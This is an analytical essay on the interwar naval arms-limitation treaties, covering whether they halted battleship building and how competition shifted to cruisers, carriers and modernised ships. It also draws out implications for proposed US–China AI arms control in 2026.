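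Some scholars traced the danger to a difference between democracies and other governments. Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) covers American policy from the Washington conference to the last London conference. May groups it with other works by political scientists who drew two warnings from the naval treaties. A government should not sign an arms agreement unless public support for it is likely to last, and it should not assume that public opinion will restrain the other side as it restrains a democracy. In the more polemical *Scraps of Paper* (1988), Harlow Hyde stressed the risks of any arms control agreement. Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, endorsed the book's arguments.

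The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applied this history to AI in May 2026, a week before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing. Its article *AI Dialogue with China* advises talking but signing nothing, because a formal limit can fail in two ways. One is that a party can leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners are still affected by the limits. According to the article, Japan did this after giving notice in 1934, although the old limits bound it until the end of 1936. The other navies had designed their ships and plans around the treaty for years, and they could not quickly undo that work. In the article's words, the treaty had "merely reorganized the competition" in favour of the country most willing to abandon it.

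A party can also stay in the agreement and cheat. The article's example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban that the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The article describes this outcome as worse than the naval one because the countries that complied never saw the defection coming.

Both dangers grow when compliance is hard to check and defection is easy, and the institute thinks both are true of AI. It concludes that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." A battleship's tonnage gave a fair idea of its power, but the number of parameters in a model (the values set during training) is a poor guide to what the model can do. A research programme that broke a treaty would also look the same from outside as one that obeyed it.

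The institute does favour talks on crisis communications and voluntary norms, and it cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. It was uneasy that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, would lead the American side, because finance officials might agree to binding commitments that looked like achievements. So far the two governments have stayed close to its advice. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that China confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups.

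Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and argue that China wants an AI agreement because it intends to break it. They argue that American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Communist Party would prevent their enforcement in China. China also trails in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. Their historical parallels are Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty of 1919 and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. The German case extends the R Street argument by showing that detecting a breach is not enough, because the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the political will to act.

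Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could measure. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips and manufacturing tools unilaterally, and to press its allies to do the same.

### Politics decided, and the treaties recorded it

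Costlow's first lesson from 1922 is that arms control usually ratifies what governments have already decided, which fits poorly with his complaint about slow rearmament. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to plan on ten years without a major war, Congress wanted a balanced budget, and Admiral Katō, who had planned Japan's eight-eight fleet, privately admitted that "there was no chance" of building it. If that is right, the conference gave governments a respectable way to do what they would have had to do anyway. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, took a similar view after the Geneva talks failed in 1927. He thought that reason and each country's economic circumstances were the real limits on navies, and that treaties were welcome but unnecessary.

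Relative power also mattered. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, argue that tight budgets and liberal politics made governments willing to negotiate, but that fear of American shipyards made Britain and Japan settle. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister in 1921, had little doubt that the Americans would win a race, and Katō was sure that Japan could not compete. A treaty let both countries hold the United States to a smaller navy than it could afford. Costlow quotes Katō telling his colleagues that since Japan was so much weaker, it was better off with the Americans tied to the ratio.

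The same reasoning explains the collapse. During the Depression, Americans turned inward, and Japan's naval leaders concluded that American industrial strength would matter little if no president had the will to use it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, governments in the 1920s believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s spending on warships seemed a way out of the slump. On this account, the treaty's clauses did not cause the breakdown.

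Signing a treaty did little to reconcile the powers either. Costlow notes that Japan's official defence policy began to treat war with the United States as inevitable while the two countries were agreeing to limit their fleets. Countries that remain rivals after an agreement can compete in weapons it doesn't limit. The Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull made this point in a 1973 essay on the naval treaties as a precedent for nuclear arms talks. In May's summary, Bull argued that limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and that limits on intercontinental missiles alone might have a similar effect. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, an international security think tank, calls the naval holiday "a fiction" in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), since the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines.

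Krepon nevertheless rejects the idea that the treaties left the United States unprepared. He cites Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation to London in 1930. Stimson wrote in his memoirs that the lack of shipbuilding in the years that followed was due to Congress and the President, backed by the public, rather than to the treaty. Someone who thinks politics decides whether ships are built can therefore defend the treaties against Morison, but can give them little credit for the halt.

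In *Sunken Treaties*, Emily Goldman (1994) takes a more hopeful view of what politics can do. She distinguishes arms control that combines limits on forces with the settlement of political disputes from arms control that deals only with technical limits. The Washington conference tried to do both. Alongside the naval treaty, Britain, Japan, France and the United States promised to consult one another in a Pacific crisis, which allowed Britain and Japan to end their alliance. Nine countries also agreed to respect China's territory and keep it open to trade. The 1936 treaty dealt only with ships. Goldman argues that arms control can be used to restructure relations between powers if negotiators do not confine themselves to weapons.

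For AI, most people who reason this way are pessimistic. Dodge and Hochberg say that technology races "are about politics", a phrase they borrow from the strategist Colin Gray, and they think American and Chinese aims for the world order are incompatible. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* says the flaw in the case for a pause is political rather than moral, because governments associate AI with survival and military advantage, and neither the United States nor China trusts the other enough to slow down. In 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, the political scientist Robert Farley assesses the prospects for arms control in East Asia and sees two differences from 1921. None of the likely rivals there today is as short of money as Britain and Japan were. The Washington treaty also conceded Japan superiority in its own region, and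 the United States appears to have little interest in offering China the same.

Others conclude that a country can get a deal by making its rival want one. The Maurers apply this lesson to nuclear weapons, arguing that the United States should strengthen its forces until China and Russia fear a race as Britain and Japan did. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations follows similar logic for AI in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire expects no good faith from Beijing on AI safety and wants "maximum pressure" through export controls, alongside a narrow dialogue, to change Beijing's calculations. In practice, this approach resembles what Dodge and Hochberg recommend, but they want the advantage for its own sake, whereas the Maurers see strength as the best route to future agreements.

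People who want a moratorium can also take some comfort from this history. Maurer and Maurer record that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who helped plan the conference, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept the American proposal. Lloyd George declined to attend because he expected the conference to fail. Yet the powers signed within three months. If political change can produce an agreement that quickly, the present distrust between Washington and Beijing is weak evidence of what they might accept after, say, a serious AI accident.

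### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

- Did the treaty cause the halt? Hoffman credits it with restraining Japan, while Costlow thinks all three governments were already on their way to cutting back. The answer depends on what each navy would have built without a treaty.
- Did the rivalry move elsewhere? Krepon thinks it moved so completely that there was no real holiday. Hoffman replies that the powers could limit the next class of ship as well, as they did in 1930. It matters how much of the money and tonnage saved on battleships went into other ships, and whether those were as threatening.
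- Could the powers see cheating? Farley observes that battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide", yet he also says that Japan used secrecy to exceed the limits on size. Rivals may have been able to count ships without being able to weigh them.
- Did compliance leave Britain and the United States unready? Morison and Costlow say it did; Stimson and Hoffman blame legislatures and public opinion. A ceiling cannot by itself explain why a navy stayed far below it, so Costlow's case rests on the claim that the treaties changed what politicians were willing to fund.
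- Is a training run like a ship? R Street denies that AI has any measure like tonnage, whereas MIRI's draft would limit training by counting FLOP. Even if governments can count FLOP reliably, they may find that a halt to new runs leaves developers free to keep improving existing models, much as navies rebuilt their old battleships.

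## Did the treaty stop battleship building, or had the money run out?

The United States, Britain and Japan began no capital ships between January 1923 and December 1936. Costlow and Hoffman disagree about how much of this pause the treaties caused. The evidence differs for the ships under construction in 1921, the rest of the 1920s and the 1930s, so these are best considered separately.

### Keels laid and ships scrapped

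| Year | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1920 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1921 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1922 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1923–31 (each year) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1932 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1933 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1934 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1935 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1936 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1937 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

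The American figure fell in 1921 because the navy had already begun all sixteen capital ships of the 1916 programme. Britain had begun no capital ships since the war, but on 26 October 1921, less than three weeks before Hughes spoke, it ordered four battlecruisers.

The Americans and Japanese began building 21 ships between 1919 and 1921. Two of these entered service as battleships and four as aircraft carriers. Of the other fifteen, an earthquake wrecked one, the navies sank two, and shipbreakers scrapped twelve.

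Maurer and Maurer write that the three powers agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships. That number seems to come from Hughes's opening proposal rather than the signed treaty. His list had 70 ships, or 66 without the four battlecruisers that Britain had not yet begun building. According to Arms Control Wonk, the United States gave up 771,000 tons under the final agreement, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, about 5 per cent less in total than Hughes had proposed.

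Of the ships the treaty listed for scrapping, only the new ones are good evidence of what it changed, since navies were getting rid of old ships anyway. Britain sold the battlecruisers *Inflexible* and *Indomitable* for scrap on 1 December 1921, two months before the treaty was signed, and both are still on the list. A copy of the list at the National Library of New Zealand gives each ship's age. The American section starts with *Maine* and *Missouri*, both aged 20, and later includes *Washington*, *South Dakota* and *Indiana*, all aged 0.

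### The case that the money had run out

Britain had the clearest financial reasons to stop. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) traces British naval policy through Cabinet and Admiralty papers. The war had raised the national debt from about £650 million to nearly £7,800 million, and servicing it took two fifths of tax revenue. In early 1919 the Admiralty agreed to cancel three sister ships of *Hood* because their design predated Jutland, the German fleet was no longer a threat, and merchant shipbuilders needed the slipways.

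That June, Walter Long, the minister in charge of the navy, asked for £171 million for the year, more than three times the highest pre-war figure. He explained that £75 million was for one-off costs left over from the war and £45 million for pay rises the Cabinet had already approved. The remaining £51 million was roughly what the navy had cost before 1914.

On 11 August 1919 the British Cabinet's finance committee met without anyone from the navy. It told the armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, which became known as the Ten Year Rule. It also set a target of £60 million for future naval budgets and discussed halting naval construction. In 1921 the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent, as Maurer and Maurer note, and the country's most powerful newspaper owners attacked warship building as waste.

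Japan's naval budget grew almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to Costlow. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister just as the conference opened, wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on infrastructure and education. Admiral Katō, the navy's leader, admitted privately that Japan could not build the eight-eight fleet, which suggests that he agreed on the need to spend less.

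The American government could afford its ships, but many in Congress did not want to pay for them. Before he called for a conference, Senator Borah had tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, yet when Congress authorised eight large ones in the mid-1920s, it at first funded only two. In 1936 the navy's building plans would not have brought the fleet up to its treaty limits until 1942. Since Congress was slow to fund even the ships the treaty allowed, it seems unlikely that it would have paid for many of those the treaty forbade.

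Some of the delay was administrative. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1938) explains that the navy could once propose a ship in March and start buying it in July. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created a Bureau of the Budget and made that process much longer.

Gamble thinks most historians put too much weight on Britain's finances, and argues that the Cabinet had also stopped believing that battleships decided wars at sea. Arguments in 1920 over Jutland and submarines led the Cabinet to set up an inquiry, independent of the Admiralty, into the battleship's future. The Cabinet then accepted the treaty against the Admiralty's advice. If Gamble is right, Britain might have built fewer battleships even with enough money. But the Cabinet had not lost all faith in them, because its delegates in Washington insisted on building two.

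### What the shortage of money does not explain

Governments that had run out of money would probably have stopped ordering ships, and these governments had not stopped. Britain ordered its four battlecruisers two years after adopting the Ten Year Rule, in the middle of its worst slump. Japan laid the keel of *Atago* ten days after Hughes asked it to give up both *Atago* and *Takao*, and laid the keel of *Takao* five weeks after his request. A keel costs little, and Japan may have wanted something to bargain with, but it had not abandoned the programme.

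American shipyards kept working on the six *South Dakota*-class battleships until the week the treaty was signed. The ships were then between 11 and 38 per cent complete, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS South Dakota (BB 49)*. The navy cancelled the battlecruiser *Constellation* on the day the treaty came into force in August 1923, and the six battleships stayed on the slipways until that October and November. If the government had only wanted to save money, it could have sold the hulls in 1922. Keeping them for another year and a half suggests that the Americans wanted to be able to resume work if another power failed to ratify.

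British policy had depended on American building since the peace conference in Paris. In March 1919 Lloyd George agreed to sink Britain's share of the captured German fleet, on the understanding that the United States would stop building against Britain. The Americans did not share that understanding. Walter Long, First Lord of the Admiralty, then warned that Britain might have to put the German ships to use if the Americans went ahead with their programme. The question lapsed in June, when the German crews sank the ships themselves.

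A month later Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the Cabinet, wrote a paper on national policy, which Gamble summarises. Hankey wanted large savings on the navy and considered war with the United States almost unthinkable. But he insisted that the British fleet must not become weaker than the American one, in case a hostile president put pressure on Britain. He suggested persuading the Americans to cut their navy too. In March 1920 the government publicly committed itself to a navy at least as strong as any other. Britain could therefore stop building on its own for a year or two, as it did, but not indefinitely while fifteen American capital ships were under construction.

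Japanese officials reasoned the same way. When Katō asked Tokyo whether he could accept a ratio of 60 per cent, senior naval officials replied that if the conference failed, a building race "far keener than at present" was inevitable. They expected Japan to lose that race, but they did not suggest it would stay out. Costlow quotes this reply to show how much American shipyards mattered. The reply also weakens his argument that the treaty only confirmed cuts governments had already chosen, since these officials expected more building without a treaty.

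A treaty also gave finance ministers a way to overrule their admirals. According to The National Interest, Takahashi told the Diet that Japan could cut military spending "because of the Washington Conference". As finance minister again in the 1930s, he said he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan left the treaties, but rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

### The French and Italian exemptions

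France and Italy are the closest examples of what navies did without a ban. The treaty allowed both to begin new battleships from 1927, but France did not begin its first, *Dunkerque*, until December 1932, and Italy began two in October 1934.

A shortage of money could explain why France and Italy delayed building, which would suggest that the three larger navies might also have built little in those years even without the treaty. But France and Italy had no new battleships to match, because the treaty had stopped the larger navies from building any. France began *Dunkerque* in response to a new class of German armoured ships, and Italy's new battleships followed *Dunkerque*. The ban on the three largest navies may therefore have restrained France and Italy too, even though it did not apply to them.

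### Which ships a world without the treaty would have had

The three navies gave up 23 new capital ships that they had begun or ordered. The last column of the table is a judgement based mainly on how far work had gone and how much each government wanted the ship.

| Ships | State in February 1922 | What happened to them | Chance of completion without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington* (US) | Afloat, over 75% complete | Sunk as a target, 1924 | Very high |
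| *Tosa*, *Kaga* (Japan) | Both launched | One scuttled, one became a carrier | High |
| Six *South Dakota* class (US) | 11–38% complete | Sold for scrap, 1923 | Good for some, poor for all six |
| Six battlecruisers (US) | On the slipways | Two became carriers, four scrapped | Uncertain |
| *Amagi*, *Akagi* (Japan) | Begun in December 1920 | One wrecked by an earthquake, one became a carrier | Fair |
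| *Atago*, *Takao* (Japan) | Just begun | Scrapped | Low |
| Four battlecruisers (Britain) | Ordered, not begun | Cancelled | Dependent on American building |

The most cautious estimate is that the treaty kept only the first three ships in the table from joining the fleets as capital ships. The highest estimate is all 23, but if those had been completed, Britain would probably not have built the two smaller battleships that the treaty allowed. The planned British and Japanese battleships with 18-inch guns were unlikely to be completed, since Katō doubted that Japan could afford its own and Britain had not ordered any.

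How many battleships would have been built without a treaty depends largely on why there was no treaty. If Harding had never called a conference, Borah and his allies would probably have kept cutting the navy's funds, and the yards might have finished the American ships slowly or not at all. Britain could then have postponed its battlecruisers. But if the conference had met and failed, Harding would have had a strong case for building. He told his navy secretary that he wanted a proposal "sufficiently drastic" to guarantee Congress's support if any European power balked. Maurer and Maurer likewise think a refusal by Britain and Japan would have let him push through a naval buildup.

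Historians who play down the treaty tend to imagine the first of these worlds, while those who stress the fear of American shipyards imagine the second. Hoffman's claim that the American navy would have been no larger without treaties is hard to accept in either world for *Washington*, which was nearly finished, but it is more plausible for the battlecruisers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, present-day historians generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending, though it adds that the treaties depended on international conditions, which were favourable in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s.

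### The later years of the holiday

Once the navies had disposed of the ships of 1921, they had little reason to begin new ones for several years, because their best battleships were young and legislatures were cutting naval budgets. Money was shorter in some countries than in others. In the 1920s Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, much of it in cruisers. But nothing suggests that any of the three was eager to start another battleship before about 1928, so the treaty deserves only modest credit for the lull.

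The 1930 extension, which cancelled 26 scheduled ships, is stronger evidence that the treaty stopped battleship building. For the first two or three years, though, the Depression might have prevented construction anyway, since governments were still trying to cut spending.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation after 1933. Soon after taking office that year, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered nearly $250 million spent on new warships, and the next year Congress approved more than a hundred ships. None of the ships begun before 1937 was a battleship. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the holiday ended, and of three more by the end of July. Its government clearly had the money and wanted to build before that date, so the holiday was almost certainly what held it back in these last years. The Americans were less impatient and began their first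 new battleship in October.

### Papers that could settle the question

Statements by ministers and admirals during or after the conference are weak evidence, because they were bargaining or defending the result. Budget papers from before the conference opened on 12 November 1921 would be better evidence.

The most useful British evidence would be the Treasury and Cabinet papers on the four battlecruisers. If ministers had set aside money for several years of construction, the treaty stopped ships that Britain meant to build. If they had approved only a first payment, the order may have been mainly a signal to Washington. The 1919 figures are no help here, because the government changed its policy in 1920.

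In the United States, the new Bureau of the Budget was probably preparing the next year's naval estimates while Hughes was secretly drafting his plan. If the estimates included enough money to build all fifteen ships at full pace, that would be strong evidence against the view that building was about to stop anyway. A large cut would support that view, particularly if the officials who proposed it didn't know about the plan.

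Katō made his remark about the eight-eight fleet before the conference but after learning of the American invitation, when he already had reason to hope for a cheaper alternative. The Japanese finance ministry's drafts from the first half of 1921 would show whether it still planned to pay for all sixteen ships by 1927. That would settle the question only for the complete fleet, because *Tosa* and *Kaga* were close enough to completion that Japan could have finished both even if it had dropped most of the programme.

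## Where the building went: cruisers, aircraft carriers and rebuilt battleships

The building holiday left the three largest navies with shipyards, designers and at least some money. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the US Navy, listed ways to make up for the Pacific bases that the Washington treaty had ruled out. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, he wanted 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, more carrier aviation, modernised battleships and longer-range submarines. President Calvin Coolidge told him to set priorities. Over the next decade all the main navies spent money on most of the items on his list.

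### How a ceiling became the standard size

Before the treaty a cruiser normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American cruisers usually had 6-inch guns. The treaty's limits were set well above that to leave room for the British *Hawkins* class, ships of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns that the Royal Navy had designed to hunt German raiders over long distances. Within a few years all five navies were building to those limits.

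The treaty was only partly responsible, since American officers already wanted such ships, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994). Those who served in London during the war had admired the *Hawkins* design, and in 1920 the General Board received a plan for ten "scout cruisers" of 10,000 tons. Because the fleet had few bases in the Pacific, it needed ships with large fuel tanks, and the Board wanted a range of 10,000 miles and a speed of 35 knots. Its studies of guns were less decisive. An 8-inch gun would score fewer hits than a 6-inch gun, but each hit would do more damage. It fired more slowly because its 250-pound shells had to be loaded by machinery, while a sailor could load the 100-pound 6-inch shells by hand. The Board chose the 8-inch gun, and Fanning suspects it did so because the gun was larger.

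The treaty then gave every navy a reason to copy the choice. A cruiser would probably serve for about twenty years, and one with 6-inch guns might meet an opponent with 8-inch guns at any time in that period. A ship built to the limit was also the safest investment, because no rival could lawfully build a stronger cruiser.

A 10,000-ton ship could not combine 8-inch guns, high speed, long range and thick armour, so most of the early ships had very little armour. In 1926 the Admiralty's controller, who oversaw shipbuilding, thought the new *Kent* and *London* classes had too much firepower and too little protection. William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, later said publicly that the Washington conference had been wrong to set the limit so high, according to *Geneva Failure*, a press report in New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Papers Past.

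| Navy | First heavy cruiser laid down | Number laid down by end of 1930 | Tonnage at treaty ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 1924 | 15 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 1922 | 12 | 108,400 |
| United States | 1926 | 11 | 110,000 |
| France | 1924 | 6 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1925 | 6 | 60,000 |

The United States had been keenest on the type but was the last to build it. Congress authorised eight ships in December 1924, and work on the first, *Pensacola*, did not start until October 1926. British governments found cruisers easier to justify. In 1923 Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative prime minister, presented an order for eight as a way to relieve unemployment in the dockyard towns, and the Labour government that followed cut the order to five. When Churchill, as finance minister, tried to stop further orders in 1925, Baldwin sided with the navy because he guessed that Bridgeman would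 resign if he lost and that Churchill would not.

### Geneva, 1927

Coolidge called the Geneva conference partly because the Admiralty had decided to build sixteen heavy cruisers. The conference opened on 20 June 1927, and only the three largest navies took part. The American delegation, under the diplomat Hugh Gibson, proposed a single class of cruisers, limited to a total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. The Americans would also accept any lower total on the Washington ratio that the other two could agree to, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927).

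The British wanted to divide cruisers into two classes. The 5 to 5 to 3 ratio would apply to heavy cruisers, and future light cruisers would be limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, 15 heavy and 55 light. At the maximum size for each class, these would total about 560,000 tons, nearly twice the highest American figure.

Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, explained the figure of 70 cruisers. A fleet needed five cruisers for every three battleships, so 15 battleships required 25. That left 45 to protect trade. About 12 of these would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving 33 to watch 80,000 miles of sea routes, roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. Jellicoe conceded that the navy could not stop commerce raiders from entering ports outside the Mediterranean. Fanning points out that this concession made 70 look as inadequate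 as any other number.

The Americans objected to the small cruiser for several reasons. It lacked the range they wanted in the Pacific. Limiting cruiser guns to 6 inches would help Britain in wartime, because dozens of British merchant ships could carry guns that size. Congress was also unlikely to pay for anything near 600,000 tons, so the right to equality at that level would not have produced an equal fleet.

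Gibson tested the British claim that their needs were absolute and unrelated to the American fleet. According to Time's *International Cruiser Crux*, he offered to meet most of the British demand for small cruisers in return for a slight American lead in 10,000-ton ones. Bridgeman replied at once that Britain would match those "ship for ship".

In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise. Britain and the United States would each have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, with 12 heavy cruisers, and Japan would have 325,000 tons, with 8. The Americans turned it down. They disliked the 6-inch limit on other cruisers, the larger Japanese share and a clause that let navies keep extra old ships, since the old British and Japanese ships were newer than the American ones. The British Cabinet had called its delegates home and decided to insist on the 6-inch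 gun. The conference ended on 4 August without a treaty.

Fanning mainly blames the heads of government, who let their admirals decide. Rear Admiral Frank Schofield, an American adviser, thought that "we could quite well afford to break up the conference" rather than sacrifice national interests. The U.S. Naval Institute history adds that tempers were short and that each delegation misjudged what the others would do. American shipbuilders had also hired a lobbyist, William Shearer, who fed anti-British material to reporters. He became notorious, but Fanning judges that he made little difference to the talks. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise next time.

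Another reason was that the Americans had little to trade. Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen new capital ships in 1921, but in 1927 his successors had barely started on their first two heavy cruisers. *The Naval Arms Race Between the World Wars*, an unsigned essay, counts 16 cruisers less than twenty years old for the United States, 23 for Japan and 48 for Britain.

Churchill had told the Cabinet that a failure would do no great harm, since the Americans would probably build only about ten cruisers. At first he seemed to be right. Britain announced, as Time reported, that it would build only one of the three cruisers planned for the following year, while Coolidge asked for more. But in February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen large cruisers at up to $17 million each. When the powers met in London in 1930, the Americans again had a building programme that the others wanted to limit.

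### Large cruisers with smaller guns

The 1930 limits of 15 heavy cruisers for Britain and 12 for Japan matched the number those navies had already begun, so only the United States could start more. But a light cruiser could still be as large as a heavy one if its guns did not exceed 6.1 inches.

Japan used this gap first. In 1931 it laid down *Mogami*, the first of four ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and a declared displacement of 8,500 tons. The United States answered with nine *Brooklyn*-type ships of close to 10,000 tons, also with fifteen guns each, and Britain with ten ships of 9,100 to 10,000 tons with twelve guns each. Both countries had reversed their earlier positions. The General Board had argued that 6-inch guns on a 10,000-ton hull broke the American principle of fitting the heaviest guns a ship could carry. The British had wanted a 6-inch limit so that cruisers would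 be small and cheap enough to build in large numbers.

The *Mogami* class also shows how a navy could prepare for the end of a limit while that limit was still in force. The designers left room for 8-inch turrets, and in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired, Japan replaced each ship's five triple turrets with five twin 8-inch ones. It also completed two later ships, planned as light cruisers, with 8-inch guns. By December 1941 Japan had 18 heavy cruisers, as many as the United States, although the 1930 treaty had allowed Japan 12 and the United States 18.

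The re-gunning itself broke no treaty still in force, and the ships carried the guns Japan had declared for as long as the limit lasted. But the limit on guns was easier to undo than a limit on hulls would have been, because replacing turrets took months and building four new cruisers would have taken years.

### Battlecruiser hulls with flight decks

The United States and Japan each used their right to turn two condemned capital ships into aircraft carriers. The Americans chose the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the 1923 earthquake wrecked *Amagi*, and Japan used the battleship *Kaga* instead. All four ships entered service in 1927 and 1928. Britain had no such unfinished hulls and rebuilt three lightly armoured battlecruisers from the war as carriers, and France converted an unfinished battleship.

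Even the special limit of 33,000 tons was too low for the American pair, so the navy argued that the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships against aircraft and submarines also applied to conversions. According to Naval Gazing, the navy listed the ships at 33,000 tons with a footnote, but they actually displaced 36,000.

The conversions changed the scale of American naval aviation. The navy's only earlier carrier, *Langley*, was a former coal ship that could reach about 15 knots. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* could each reach 33 knots and carry more than 70 aircraft. In a 1929 exercise, *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. In 1932 *Lexington* took part in a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Jones (2026) recounts in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that the official reports on both attacks focused on operational shortcomings and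 treated the results cautiously. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King, one of the navy's leading advocates of aviation, warned against using carriers for sustained strikes.

The two big ships also used up almost half of the American allowance. According to *Carrier Evolution IV*, they left 69,000 tons for all later carriers. The navy planned to use this for five ships of 13,800 tons each. It built one, *Ranger*, found it too small and moved to ships of about 20,000 tons.

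The historian John Kuehn argues that the freeze on battleships made the US Navy stronger by 1941, and Pearlman (2010), in a review of Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, thinks he proves it. Carriers are the best evidence for this view, but the treaty only sped up something that had already started. Japan's 1920 building plan included two carriers, and American officers were asking for them before the conference. The treaty added four very large hulls that would otherwise have been scrapped, and a decade in which battleships did not compete for money. The navies still had to learn how to use the carriers, and Jones dates American mastery of massed carrier attacks to 1943 and 1944, after heavy losses.

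The four converted ships were among 23 that the powers had agreed to give up, and none of them could fight as a battleship. Some American officers took the conversions as evidence that the holiday was a sham, which goes too far.

### The quarrel over gun elevation

A gun's range depends partly on how steeply it can point upwards. On 13 of the 18 American battleships, the main guns could be raised only to about 15 degrees, which gave them a range of about 21,000 yards. That had been enough when officers watched from the masthead to see where their shells landed, but spotters in aircraft could now do this at 30,000 yards. The navy wanted to increase the maximum elevation to 30 degrees. The treaty forbade changes to the "general type of mounting" of a ship's main guns but did not mention elevation.

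The campaign for the money began with a mistake about British ships. In December 1922 naval officers told a Senate committee that modernisation would soon give the Royal Navy a gun range of 30,000 yards against 20,000 for the Americans, and that $60 million would modernise the American ships to match, as Papers Past records. Later that month Hughes said in a speech that the British had already raised the guns on a considerable number of ships, when in fact they had not raised any. London formally denied the claim in March 1923, and Hughes withdrew it.

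The corrected figures in *Naval Gun Elevations* (Papers Past) put the British advantage in gun range at 3,000 yards. By January 1925 Curtis Wilbur, the new navy secretary, was telling Congress that it was about 1,500 yards. That was 85 per cent less than the uncorrected figure from two years earlier, although the guns had not changed.

The governments also disagreed about the law. Britain held that raising the guns was a major alteration and so a breach. It promised not to do this on its own ships, and Hansard (1924), the record of debates in Parliament, confirms that it protested to Washington and was protesting to Tokyo. Japan thought the change was minor and lawful. Papers Past's *The American Navy* summarises a letter in which Hughes agreed with Japan on the law but feared that the work would revive competition. Naval Gazing reverses the British and American positions, but the documents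 of the time agree on the version given here. The treaty named nobody to settle such a dispute, so each government had to interpret the phrase for itself.

Coolidge thought the legal question was beside the point. He told reporters that $8 million was not much to spend, but that the ships would soon be obsolete and the treaty depended on public support for limitation (Coolidge, 1925, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). If governments kept undermining the treaty, he said, they would eventually "explode something" and destroy it.

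His resistance lasted less than three years. In December 1927 the House of Representatives approved $940,000 to increase the maximum elevation of the guns on *Oklahoma* and *Nevada*, provided that Coolidge did not consider it a breach, according to Warshipsresearch's *Elevation of main guns of American battleships USS Oklahoma and Nevada* (2016). Both ships came out of refits in 1929 and 1930 with guns that could elevate to 30 degrees, according to Navypedia. The *Pennsylvania* class received the same change, but *New York* and *Texas* never did, according to NavWeaps. In the 1930s Britain dropped its own objection and increased the maximum elevation of the guns on *Warspite* and several other ships from 20 to 30 degrees.

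The episode did not visibly damage the treaty, so Coolidge's warning looks exaggerated. The years of delay may have helped, because by the time the Americans acted, nobody could present the change as a sudden attempt to gain an advantage.

### Rebuilding the old fleet

The holiday made old battleships worth spending money on. According to the museum ship's history, Battleship Texas' *Modernization*, the navy would have scrapped *Texas* and *New York* in the later 1920s if new ships had arrived to replace them. Instead, it refitted *Texas* from July 1925 to November 1926.

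In most rebuilds, navies stayed close to what the treaty intended, adding thicker decks against bombs and bulges against torpedoes. They also fitted new boilers and better fire control, the instruments that aim the guns. The most ambitious rebuilds went much further.

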